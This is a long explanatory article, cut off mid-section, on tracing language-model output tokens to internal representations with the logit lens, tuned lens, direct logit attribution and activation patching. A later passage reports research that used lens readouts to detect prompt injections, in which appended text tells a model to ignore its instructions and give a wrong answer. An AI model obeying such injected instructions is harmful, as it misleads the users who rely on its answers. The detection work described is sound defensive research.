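# Tracing an Output Token to the Internal Representations That Cause It: Lenses, Gradients and Interventions in Language Models

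## What is traced, and how to pose the question

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a score to every token that could come next. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The network computes these scores through dozens of layers, and at each layer it holds an activation for each token of the text. An activation is a vector, or list of numbers, usually several thousand long. Tracing an output token means finding which of these vectors raised or lowered its score, and what information in them did so. This task belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

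A convenient example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave it to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, and the top next token was "8". To arrive at 8 the model must first work out that the animal is a spider, yet "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Such a concept is a hidden step. Tracing the "8" means asking whether some activation stands for "spider", at which layer and token, and whether the answer depends on it. (It does, at least in part: exchanging "spider" for "ant" inside the network turned the answer into 6.)

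### From text to a next-token score

The model first splits the text into tokens. Each token has a position, and a lookup table supplies a starting vector for each position, its embedding. From then on every position carries a running vector, the residual stream. A layer never overwrites this vector. It computes something from it and adds the result, so that at any one position

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output.

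Attention moves information between positions. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel. For a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, and the weights sum to one. It then adds to the stream a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions. A mask blocks later positions, so influence flows only forward through the text.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function (the original transformer used max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features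 and retrieve facts. In the spider prompt, attention has to carry whatever the model computes at "spins webs" to the last position, "is", because the model computes the scores for the next token there.

Since layers only add, the final stream at a position is the embedding plus the sum of everything that any layer wrote there. Three operations then turn it into probabilities:

1. Normalisation rescales the vector. In the common variant RMSNorm it divides every number by the root mean square of the whole vector and multiplies it by a learned gain.
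2. The unembedding, a fixed matrix, turns the rescaled vector into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits.
3. Softmax turns logits into probabilities: the probability of a token is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens.

The sum structure makes tracing practical, and only the final normalisation prevents a clean sum, because its divisor depends on the whole vector. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) fix the divisor at the value it took on the given prompt, which makes every layer's contribution to a logit exactly additive. The trace ends at the logit, so it doesn't cover what a program does after softmax, which is often a weighted random draw.

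### A network small enough to compute by hand

Few of the numbers in a real residual stream have a meaning of their own. In the following toy network all of them do. Its stream has four numbers, for (spider, ant, 8, 6) in that order. It has a single position and no normalisation, and its unembedding simply copies, so that each token's logit equals its number in the final stream. One layer remains to run, and it adds

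- max(0, 3·spider − 2) to "8"
- max(0, 3·ant − 2) to "6"

Suppose the earlier layers have processed the prompt and left the state (2, 0, 0, 0). The layer adds 3·2 − 2 = 4 to "8" and nothing to "6", because 3·0 − 2 is negative. The final logits are (2, 0, 4, 0), and softmax gives "8" a probability of 85 per cent, "spider" 12 per cent, and "ant" and "6" a little under 2 per cent each. If the value for "spider" in the initial state had been below two thirds, the layer would have added nothing to "8".

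A gradient is a list of slopes. For one output number it gives, for each number in an activation, how fast the output changes per unit of a very small change there. At (2, 0, 0, 0), raising the spider number by 0.01 raises the logit of "8" by 0.03, a slope of 3. Raising the stream's own "8" entry by 0.01 raises that logit by 0.01, a slope of 1. The remaining two entries have no influence on it, so the gradient of the "8" logit is (3, 0, 1, 0). A Jacobian is the table that results from stacking such gradients, one row per output number:

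| | spider | ant | 8 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit of "spider" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| logit of "ant" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| logit of "8" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| logit of "6" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Slopes depend on the state at which they are computed. The "ant" entry in the row for "6" is zero only while the ant number is below two thirds; at ant = 1 it would be 3.

### Content, disposition and effect

Three questions about an activation are easily confused. The first is what it encodes, for example whether someone who saw only this vector could work out that the text concerns a spider. The second is which tokens it generally makes more likely, now or later, averaged over many different texts. The third is what it did to this token on this prompt. For the toy state, the three answers differ. The vector encodes "spider". Passed straight to the unembedding, it favours the word "spider", with a logit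 of 2. On this prompt, it supplied the entire logit of 4 that made "8" the top token.

The difference between disposition and effect matters for any method that uses derivatives. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a Jacobian computed on a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with the particular way the current text uses that concept. They wanted to measure the disposition, so they averaged Jacobians over token positions and a thousand prompts. By design, the average gives little information about what happened on any one prompt.

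The same paper describes an experiment in which a representation was present during four kinds of task, but changing it altered the answers in only two. The researchers gave the model short prose passages whose language was evident but never stated. They asked it to name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches languages partway. Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the intermediate activations at similar rates in all four tasks. When the researchers replaced the internal "Spanish" with "French", the model named the language as French and changed the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

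So a concept can be readable in an activation even when the output does not depend on that readable form. Writing fluent Spanish still requires some information about the language, so the model must hold that information in another form that the exchange did not change. The test covered only eight passages, though the split was close to all-or-nothing.

### Observational and causal evidence

Observational evidence comes from reading activations without changing them. Causal evidence comes from changing an activation, letting the rest of the model run, and comparing the result with the original output.

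For some years the field lived mostly on the former. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, recount how researchers in the late 2010s trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as part of speech from a model's activations, and built up a large catalogue of what the activations contain. Often nobody checked whether the model used any of it. Interventions became popular from 2020, after Vig and colleagues proposed a way to score neurons and attention heads by their causal importance. The underlying idea is the philosopher David Lewis's account of causal dependence, on which E depends on C if E would have occurred with C and would not have occurred without it. For a network it becomes a subtraction. With m for some measure of the output, x for the prompt, and z for an activation whose natural value is z₁,

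effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

The do marks a value that the experimenter has imposed, in place of one that the model computed.

Reading alone, however accurate, cannot determine this quantity. Suppose that in a variant of the toy network, an earlier layer detected "webs" and wrote both to "spider" and, by a separate route, to "8". The spider number would then predict the answer perfectly across a thousand prompts while contributing nothing to it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) set out what each kind of evidence permits, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. They follow the statistician Judea Pearl in distinguishing three levels. If an activation predicts refusal, this shows that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activation changes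 how often the model refuses, this shows that the intervention has that effect under the conditions tested, but not that it has identified *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new attacks. The highest level covers counterfactual claims about a single case, such as the claim that a particular change would have made the model refuse a prompt it had complied with.

Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for a single traced token. A language model is a deterministic function up to the logits, and McGrath and colleagues note that this makes it an unusual object of causal study, because the experimenter knows every parameter, can read every value, and can intervene as often as desired. Rerunning the spider prompt with a changed activation shows what that edit does on that prompt. The caution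 of Joshi and colleagues is still justified on two points, because the rerun cannot establish whether the edited vector was "the spider concept" or something entangled with it, or whether another route would have produced the 8 anyway.

Published work sometimes mixes the levels. In a pilot study, the same group annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supports. They mapped verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" onto Pearl's levels, so the figure counts possible overstatement, some of which may just be the field's customary phrasing.

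### Choosing the target and the measure

A trace needs a specific target token, scored at one position. For the spider prompt, the target is "8", scored at "is". Choosing the token takes some care because "8" and "eight" are different tokens, and a model may divide its probability between them. Longer outputs are much harder to trace. Most current methods for finding the responsible parts of a network explain one token at a time, and Barez and colleagues list behaviour that spans many tokens among the open problems.

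Next comes the number that stands for "the output". The candidates behave differently, as the toy network shows.

| Measure | Value in the toy network | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "8" | 4 | Has no fixed zero point, and rises with anything that lifts many tokens together |
| Logit difference, "8" minus "6" | 4 | Can rise only because the rival fell |
| Log-probability of "8" | −0.16 | Hardly moves once "8" is the clear favourite |
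| Probability of "8" | 0.85 | The same push counts for more or less depending on the starting point |
| Rank of "8" | 1 | Registers only the crossing of a threshold |
| KL divergence between two runs | 0.87, if the second run has spider set to 0 | Counts every change in the output, relevant or not |

KL divergence compares whole distributions. It multiplies each token's probability in the original run by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the token's probability in the other run, then sums over all tokens.

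Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most because each part of the network adds a vector to the residual stream, and so adds a roughly fixed amount to the difference between two logits. The effect on probability varies with the baseline. By their account, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Adding 2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so a token at 0.2 per cent rises to about 1.5 per cent, and a token at 14 per cent rises to about 55 per cent.

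The logit difference also lets the researcher narrow the question by choosing the rival token. Suppose an attention head raises the logits of all digits equally on the spider prompt. The head does not help explain why the answer is 8 rather than 6, and its contribution cancels in the difference between those two logits. If the rival were "many" instead of "6", its contribution would count. The measure can mislead when a manipulated run strongly favours the wrong answer. Any crude damage that flattens the output will then lower that answer's logit and look like progress towards the right one, so it helps to look at the two logits separately as well.

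Measures can disagree in real models. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 XL completes factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They ran the model on a prompt naming another landmark, replaced its MLP outputs with those from the original run, position by position, and measured how much this restored the original answer. By probability, the last token of the subject mattered 4.33 times as much as its middle tokens. By logit difference, the ratio was 1.22. When they disrupted the subject with random noise instead of changing the landmark, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77 respectively, so the two measures disagreed even about which tokens mattered more.

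Measuring probability can also miss a part of the network. In the smallest GPT-2 model, head 10 of layer 11 lowers the score of the right answer on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which for negative effects meant below −0.027. But the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the altered run, so no head could lower it by more than that. The head's effect was −0.022, so it went undetected. The logit difference has no lower limit, and using it did detect the head. Both papers recommend the logit difference over probability, and Heimersheim and Nanda add that computing several measures takes almost no compute compared with running the model.

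### Choosing the unit and the comparison prompt

The researcher also chooses what counts as an internal representation. The coarsest usual choice is the whole residual-stream vector at one layer and position. Finer choices are the output of one attention or MLP block, a single attention head, or a single neuron. Mueller and colleagues distinguish neurons from directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of many activation values. Neurons are already part of the network and can be tested one at a time, although n neurons form 2ⁿ possible groups. Many concepts correspond to directions rather than individual neurons, and finding a direction requires a tool from outside the network, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder (a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few "features" out of many thousands).

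The trouble arises because a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. The toy network is simpler than any real one because each of its numbers represents one concept. Directions and learned features are easier to name than neurons, but any one of them may be only part of how a model represents a concept. Barez and colleagues note that finding a direction that pushes a model towards refusal does not show that refusal has no other representation in the model. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with whole residual-stream vectors and moving to finer components once it is clear which layers and positions matter.

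Many causal tests also need a second prompt to supply replacement activations, and the choice of that prompt determines what the test can detect. To study why a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", Heimersheim and Nanda consider "The Louvre is in", which changes only the landmark. An Italian version of the sentence would instead show where the model represents the language. For the spider prompt, "The number of legs on the animal that builds anthills is" changes the hidden step and the answer. Replacing "legs" with "wings" keeps the spider but changes the question. In practice, researchers also look for a wording with the same number of tokens so that positions line up.

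Comparing two prompts does not reveal what they share. Comparing spider with ant, for example, will not reveal a part of the network that represents "the answer is a number", however much the "8" depends on it. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of prompts strongly affected what they could detect in their sentences about John and Mary. When they altered the second mention of John, they missed most of the three heads that copy the right name to the output, but when they altered the first mentions of both names, almost every variant of the method found all three.

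### Direct and total effect

An activation can affect a logit directly, because its vector stays in the residual stream and reaches the unembedding unchanged, and indirectly, because later layers compute with it and add their own results. McGrath and colleagues define the total effect as the change in the logit when the activation is changed and every later layer is allowed to respond. The direct effect is the change in the logit when everything else is held at its values from the original run.

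Suppose we change the spider number in the toy network from 2 to 0. If we let the later layer respond, it adds nothing to the logit of "8", which falls from 4 to 0, so the total effect is −4. If we hold the layer's output at its original 4, the logit of "8" does not change, so the direct effect is zero. Both effects on the logit of "spider" are −2. A researcher who measured only direct effects would conclude that "spider" does not affect the answer.

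The direct effect of a real layer can be larger than its total effect, even though removing the layer also deprives later layers of their input. McGrath and colleagues found this for most prompts and layers when they ran 1,209 factual prompts through a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They estimated direct effects by passing each layer's output through the unembedding, and total effects by replacing that output with the one from another prompt. The total effect was usually smaller because later layers partly made up for what was missing, and the two measures correlated poorly in all but the late layers. The direct effect measures what a layer contributes while the network is intact, and the total effect measures how much the output suffers without it, so neither is the layer's "true" importance.

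Terminology varies between papers. Mueller and colleagues use "indirect effect" for the prompt's influence on the output through an activation, which they measure by changing the activation and letting the change affect all later computation. This is also the activation's own total effect on the output.

The model computes the logits for the token after "is" only from the residual stream at "is". An activation at "webs" can affect them only if attention heads carry its information to that position, so its direct effect on the "8" is exactly zero, whatever its total effect.

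## Reading intermediate states with the logit lens

The unembedding normally runs once, on the last residual-stream vector. But the residual stream has the same length at every layer, so the matrix also accepts any earlier state. The logit lens applies the model's own output step early. For one layer ℓ and one token position, it passes the residual stream through the final normalisation and the unembedding, then sorts the vocabulary by score:

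lens logits at layer ℓ = unembedding × normalise(stream after layer ℓ).

The method uses only the activations from an ordinary run, so it needs no training or second prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the usual display, a grid of layers by token positions where each cell shows the top token and one number, such as its probability. For the spider prompt, a researcher would scan the columns at "webs" and "is" for the layer where "spider" or "8" first ranks high.

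In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out that the true logits come from the stream after layer ℓ plus everything that later layers add to it, and that the lens sets this addition to zero. In the toy network, the lens turns the state (2, 0, 0, 0) into the same four logits, and softmax gives "spider" 71 per cent and the other three tokens just under 10 per cent each. This is a correct reading of what the vector encodes, but it would be the same if the last layer made no use of the spider entry, because the calculation leaves that layer out.

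### Why it can work, and what it assumes

The lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist. The post points out that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still carry out the same computation, but produce only nonsense under the lens. Transformers are less likely to do this because each layer adds to the stream, so existing directions stay in place unless a layer learns to change them. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

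Belrose and colleagues tested this idea of gradual refinement on Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers. They skipped one layer at a time. Skipping the first layer made the model much worse at predicting text, but skipping any other layer barely changed its accuracy. They also compared what each layer adds with the gradient of the prediction error. In every layer, at least 95 per cent of the additions pointed towards lower error. The alignment was weak (the cosine never exceeded 0.05 in size, where 1 would mean perfect alignment), but far stronger than expected by chance in a space with so many dimensions.

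The lens assumes that a concept keeps the same direction from layer ℓ to the output, but none of this shows that it does. Suppose a variant of the toy network stores "spider" in the fourth slot until the last layer, which reads it from there, clears the slot and adds 4 to "8". The final answer is again "8", but the lens reads the state before the last layer, (0, 0, 0, 2), as "6". Later methods insert a matrix before the normalisation to translate between layers. The logit lens is the special case in which that matrix is the identity.

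### What the lens showed in GPT-2

nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, while it read part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the earliest layers the top tokens were sometimes nonsense. Then came shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, followed by better ones, and the distribution often came close to the final one long before the last layer. After "an aut", an intermediate readout was "oreceptor", which later gave way to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the intermediate guess was "million" and the final prediction a comma, although the text continued with "billion". A readout can thus differ both from the model's eventual output and from the truth.

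The current input token almost never ranked first, even in early layers. At first, nostalgebraist concluded that the network discards its input immediately and works on predictions from then on, but softened this claim in an addendum. The evidence was a plot of KL divergence from the final distribution. KL divergence is not a distance, so a large jump on the plot need not mean a large move away from the input. When plotted by rank, many input tokens stayed in the hundreds or thousands, which is high in a vocabulary of 50,000.

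In one of the post's examples, the text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and the model correctly predicted the second "plasma". At the predicting position, "plasma" ranked low until the very last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", however, the word stayed unusually prominent through the layers. The model evidently held enough information to copy the word but retrieved it late. Someone who looked only at the predicting position would have concluded that the relevant representation formed at the end of the network.

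### Splitting one logit into contributions

The lens reads a running total. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can also project each addend separately, which is called direct logit attribution. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, put the two side by side: the lens tracks the partial sums across depth, and direct logit attribution gives the individual terms. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, derive the decomposition without the final normalisation. With RMSNorm included, it reads

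logit of w = embedding · d + Σ (attention output of layer ℓ) · d + Σ (MLP output of layer ℓ) · d,

where the sums run over all layers and d is the unembedding vector of token w, multiplied entry by entry by the learned gain and divided by ρ, the root mean square of the final stream. In the toy network, the method credits the "8" entirely to the last layer and gives the spider entry nothing, because it measures direct effects only.

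The decomposition is exact as long as ρ stays at the value it took on this prompt. It does not describe what would happen if a term were absent, since ρ would change too. Suppose we add RMSNorm with a gain of 1 to the toy network. The final stream (2, 0, 4, 0) has a root mean square of 2.24, so the logit of "spider" is 2/2.24 = 0.89. Without the last layer, the stream would be (2, 0, 0, 0), its root mean square 1 and the logit of "spider" 2. The last layer lowers that logit by 1.11 without writing anything to the spider entry, and direct logit attribution records a contribution of zero. Chlenski and colleagues separate these two parts for any change to the stream, from h to h′. With f for the divisor, the change in the normalised vector is

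(h − h′)/f(h) + h′ · (f(h′) − f(h)) / (f(h) f(h′)).

The first term is the change at the old scale, and the second comes from rescaling everything else. When sentences were deleted from prompts, the second term had only a small effect on the difference between two answers' logits, so holding ρ fixed introduces little error for that kind of change.

An attention output is a sum over heads and the positions they read from, so the attribution can also be divided among those heads and positions. Ferrando and colleagues did this for GPT-2 Small with the prompt "A report about the Impressionists", after which the model assigns "has" a probability of 2.2 per cent and "have" 0.1 per cent, a logit difference of 3.1. Their method attributed the preference for the singular mainly to "report", the head noun of the subject, even though the plural "Impressionists" is closer. This required estimating how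 much each position's vector had already mixed with its neighbours', because the vector at "report" in layer 8 no longer represents that word alone. On datasets where grammar determines which earlier word matters, the method identified that word more consistently than the gradient- and deletion-based methods they compared it with.

A researcher can also sort the whole vocabulary by a component's projection to see which tokens the component promotes or suppresses. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) built an interactive program for this, described in *LM Transparency Tool*. In one example, OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, is about to complete the year in which a war that began in 1732 ended, and the MLP in layer 10 promotes numbers above 32. In another example, neurons in layer 5 suppress the current input token.

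A token's logit is the sum of many contributions, most of which cancel out. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) divided the logit of the predicted token among individual MLP neurons and attention channels in 18 models. The contributions against the prediction added up to a median of seven times the net sum. If importance is a component's share of the total ignoring sign, a single prediction seems to depend on thousands of components, and in some models on up to 200,000. Measured against the net sum, 53 components accounted for 90 per cent of a prediction in the model Oskin studied most closely, a GPT-2-sized network trained for the paper. Eight components were enough to produce the same token when every other component at that position was set to zero, while eight random components failed in all 115 attempts. These results come from a single-author preprint, but in any model the largest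 contribution may be cancelled by another.

### When a later layer erases what an earlier one wrote

We can build such a pair in the toy network with an early head that adds 3 to the logit of "8" on every text and a later head that reads that 3 and adds −3. Direct logit attribution assigns +3 to the first head and −3 to the second. If we remove the first head, the second has nothing to cancel and writes nothing, so the logit of "8" does not change. Someone who looked only at the first head's +3 would conclude that it helps produce the answer.

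In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that later attention heads remove most of an earlier head's output from the residual stream in gelu-4l, a four-layer model trained for interpretability research. They were testing an earlier conjecture that some components do "memory management". Because the residual stream has limited room, these components would clear out earlier layers' output once it is no longer needed there. They measured this with the projection ratio (a · b)/|b|², which gives the share of vector b present in vector a. Here b was the output of head 2 in layer 0, and a was the residual stream at successive points. Over 300 samples of training text, the ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed close to 1 through the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2.

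Six of the eight heads in layer 2 caused the erasure, together writing the negative of about 91 per cent of the early head's output. To check that this depended on the early head's output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the input that determines what the six heads write, changing nothing else. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the later heads reading the early head's output.

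They then looked for predictions that direct logit attribution would explain wrongly. They picked four tokens whose unembedding vectors line up with the early head's output ("bottom", "State", "Church" and a double underscore) and wrote a prompt for each that made it the natural continuation. One prompt was about something in a cupboard, either on the top or on the "bottom". In all four cases, direct logit attribution showed the early head favouring the right token over the runner-up. But when they ran the head on 300 samples of unrelated text instead, its measured contribution stayed about the same, while other heads that had scored highly on these prompts lost much of their score under the same test. The early head favoured "bottom" whatever the text was about, and the heads in layer 2 removed most of that effect.

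On ordinary text, the contributions of the early head and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61 per cent of the contribution the method attributed to the early head. This evidence covers one head in one small model, and the paper makes no claim about how common erasure is. It recommends two checks that take little effort. The first is to compare the attribution across prompts with different right answers, which reveals any push that stays the same regardless of the answer. The second is to follow the attribution with activation patching, which includes the response of later layers.

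### Where the readout breaks down

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on several other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it failed to extract useful information from the GPT-Neo family of open models, and that a modified lens that also runs the model's last layer helped only partly. In one example from Belrose and colleagues, the lens produces no interpretable readout from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. They found it similarly unreliable on BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and on OPT-125m. In both, the top token was often the current input token in more than half the layers, whereas GPT-2 had shown almost the reverse. Interpreting these readouts as successive guesses at the next token would wrongly suggest that the model was predicting a repeat of the current token.

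Readouts that look sensible can still be biased. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens probabilities for each vocabulary token over a large body of text and compared them with the averages for the model's real output. The two sets of averages should roughly agree if the lens only shows earlier, less certain predictions. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between them was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The same measure was only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small Pythia model and one about 75 times its size. So when a token's score falls between two layers, the later layer may have added evidence against it, or the lens may give that token too high a score at the earlier layer on every text.

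Belrose and colleagues trace the logit lens's failures to several causes. Later layers may add the same thing on every text. If the last layer always adds 3 to the logit of "6", earlier layers can learn to leave it 3 too low, and a lens that sets later additions to zero will then give "6" too low a logit on every text. A few entries of the residual stream also vary far more than the rest, and these entries differ between layers. Even with them removed, the pattern of variation across the remaining entries changes gradually with depth and often sharply at the final layer. Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens addresses these problems by learning a correction for each layer.

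The wrong coordinates can also hide a real connection. Oskin scored how strongly components in the middle of the network (writers) drive the later components that read them (readers). When Oskin scored the writer through the unembedding and the reader in its own layer's coordinates, the scores had a correlation of −0.02, as if the two were unconnected. Scoring both in the reader's coordinates gave a correlation of 0.28.

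A poor logit lens readout is weak evidence that information is missing. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, contrasts the lens with probes: a high lens score shows that the answer lies along a direction the output step can already read, but a probe might still decode the answer when the score is low. Some information may also have no suitable token, since the lens only scores single vocabulary items.

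### What researchers still use it for

Despite these problems, the lens remains a common first step because it takes almost no computation. Researchers often use it to look for the hidden step in two-step questions. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on artificial facts, so that they knew exactly what its training data contained. Each question names an entity and two relations, much as the spider prompt combines "the animal that spins webs" with "number of legs". The lens showed a high probability for the intermediate entity at the first relation by layer 5, and the probability of the final answer began to rise at the second relation after that layer.

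They tested this hypothesis by replacing the layer 5 vector for the intermediate entity with one taken from a different fact about the same entity. As training went on, the model more often gave the right answer despite the swap, whereas random noise in the same place lowered its accuracy, so the lens had identified a state that the model used.

The same network could not answer two-step questions whose second fact had appeared in training only on its own, although it had learned both facts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the lower layers formed the intermediate entity correctly, but that the upper layers had learned to look up a second fact from it only if two-step questions in training had used that fact. On the questions the network failed, a readout showing the correct intermediate entity would be accurate but would not predict the network's answer.

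Large pretrained models may not follow the same order as that small network. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports which entities are decodable at each layer while models answer multi-step questions. Intermediate entities were decodable at the last token, which suggests that the models do represent them. But the final answer often became decodable at the last token no later than the intermediate entities did at the question's subject. For four-step questions in Llama 3, the answer became decodable before the first intermediate entity in every setting tested. Either the model reaches some answers without going through the steps in order, or an entity becomes decodable only some layers after the model has begun to use it. Decoding alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so the order in which concepts become decodable does not show that the earlier one caused the later one.

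Other studies use the lens to measure when an answer settles. Halawi and colleagues, as cited by Belrose and colleagues, found that when a prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers, predictions read from earlier layers are often more accurate than the final one, so later layers sometimes override a better answer. Kongmanee gave GPT-2 questions with three or five documents, one of which held the answer. When that document was in the middle, there were more layers between the one where the right token first ranked highest and the one from which it stayed highest. These results are preliminary and concern a small, old model. For models that take images as well as text, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines a margin at each layer as the lens logit of the right answer minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. It then splits the margin's growth into attention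 and MLP contributions.

The lens can also show what additional training has put into a model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examines models trained to have a known quirk, such as one involving Italian food or military submarines. It applies the lens both to the trained model's activations and to their difference from the original model's, then adds up the probability of tokens related to the quirk. In a 16-layer OLMo model, the readout at layer 7 was at or below noise level in almost every case. The one exception, for submarines, was still about ten times weaker than at layers 14 and 15. Some earlier work had concentrated on the middle layer, where the quirk would have gone almost unnoticed in this model.

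## Lenses trained to predict the output

The tuned lens keeps the normalisation and unembedding of the logit lens and adds a learned correction before them. Belrose and colleagues fit a separate correction for each intermediate layer, so that the readout from that layer is as close as possible to the model's final output distribution.

### Fitting one map per layer

The correction has two parts. A learned square matrix A, which can rotate, stretch and mix the activation's entries, translates directions at layer ℓ into those at the output. A learned constant vector b then stands in for what later layers add, which the logit lens sets to zero:

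tuned lens logits at layer ℓ = unembedding × normalise(A · stream after layer ℓ + b).

A matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant is called an affine map. Each layer has its own A and b, and training proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on a text, keeping the residual stream at every layer and the final distribution at every position.
2. Compute the lens readout for each of these activations.
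3. Compute the KL divergence of the readout from the final distribution, averaged over positions and texts. This is the loss.
4. Adjust A and b by gradient descent to lower it. The model's own weights, including the unembedding, stay frozen.

Every A starts as the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and every b starts at zero. The tuned lens is therefore the same as the logit lens before training, and training changes it only where doing so lowers the loss.

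Where they could, Belrose and colleagues trained the lenses on part of the validation text from the model's original training and tested them on another part. Training took 250 steps of 2¹⁸ tokens, about 66 million in all. Their code fits the lenses for all layers of a model in under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. Reusing the model's unembedding helps limit the computation needed. In GPT-J, which has 4,096 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens, each A has about 17 million entries, while each layer's new unembedding would have 206 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembeddings also needed much more training and often predicted worse.

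A tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output distribution, regardless of which word came next in the text. After "model with 175", a tuned lens for GPT-2 would have learned to show the comma that the model predicted, not the "billion" in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training would not reward the lens for working out things that the model has not, as training a probe on correct answers does.

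### Improvements over the logit lens

Belrose and colleagues compared the two lenses by perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability of the actual next token. Lower is better, and a uniform guess among 20 tokens has a perplexity of 20. In the Pythia models and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the tuned lens had lower perplexity throughout the network, and its results varied less between separately trained models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave sensible predictions at much earlier layers than the logit lens did, with far less bias towards particular tokens.

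A fitted lens often works beyond the layer and model it was trained on. A map trained for one layer usually gave only slightly worse predictions when applied to neighbouring layers. Belrose and colleagues also trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, the LLaMA lens's predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than those of a lens trained on Vicuna, and on a set of conversations they were no worse.

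They then used the lens to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine test sets, with and without an added message telling it to ignore other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each question, they recorded the lens's log-probability for every answer option at every layer. An outlier detector trained only on normal prompts then scored how unusual these values were. The table gives results for five of the nine sets as AUROC, the probability that a random injected prompt scores as more unusual than a random normal one (guessing gives 0.5).

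| Test set | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Distance baseline | Model accuracy, normal → injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |

The tuned lens usually beat the logit lens. But the baseline, which only measures how far a middle-layer activation is from those of normal prompts, did better than the tuned lens on two of the nine sets and worse on only one, so detecting these attacks did not require translating activations into tokens.

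For each question, Belrose and colleagues also recorded the layer after which the top token stopped changing, and compared it with how late in training the model's answer stopped changing. With the tuned lens, the two were positively correlated on all 11 reported test sets. With the logit lens, the correlation was weaker on eight of them and negative on two.

### A number that predicts the answer but has no effect

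The loss rewards the lens for using any information about the final distribution that an affine map can extract, whether or not later layers use it. Suppose we add a fifth number, "flag", to the toy network's state. Earlier layers set it to 1 when the answer is 8 and to 0 otherwise, but neither the last layer nor the unembedding uses it. Before the last layer, the state is (2, 0, 0, 0, 1) on the spider prompt and (0, 2, 0, 0, 0) on the ant prompt. The final logits are still (2, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 4).

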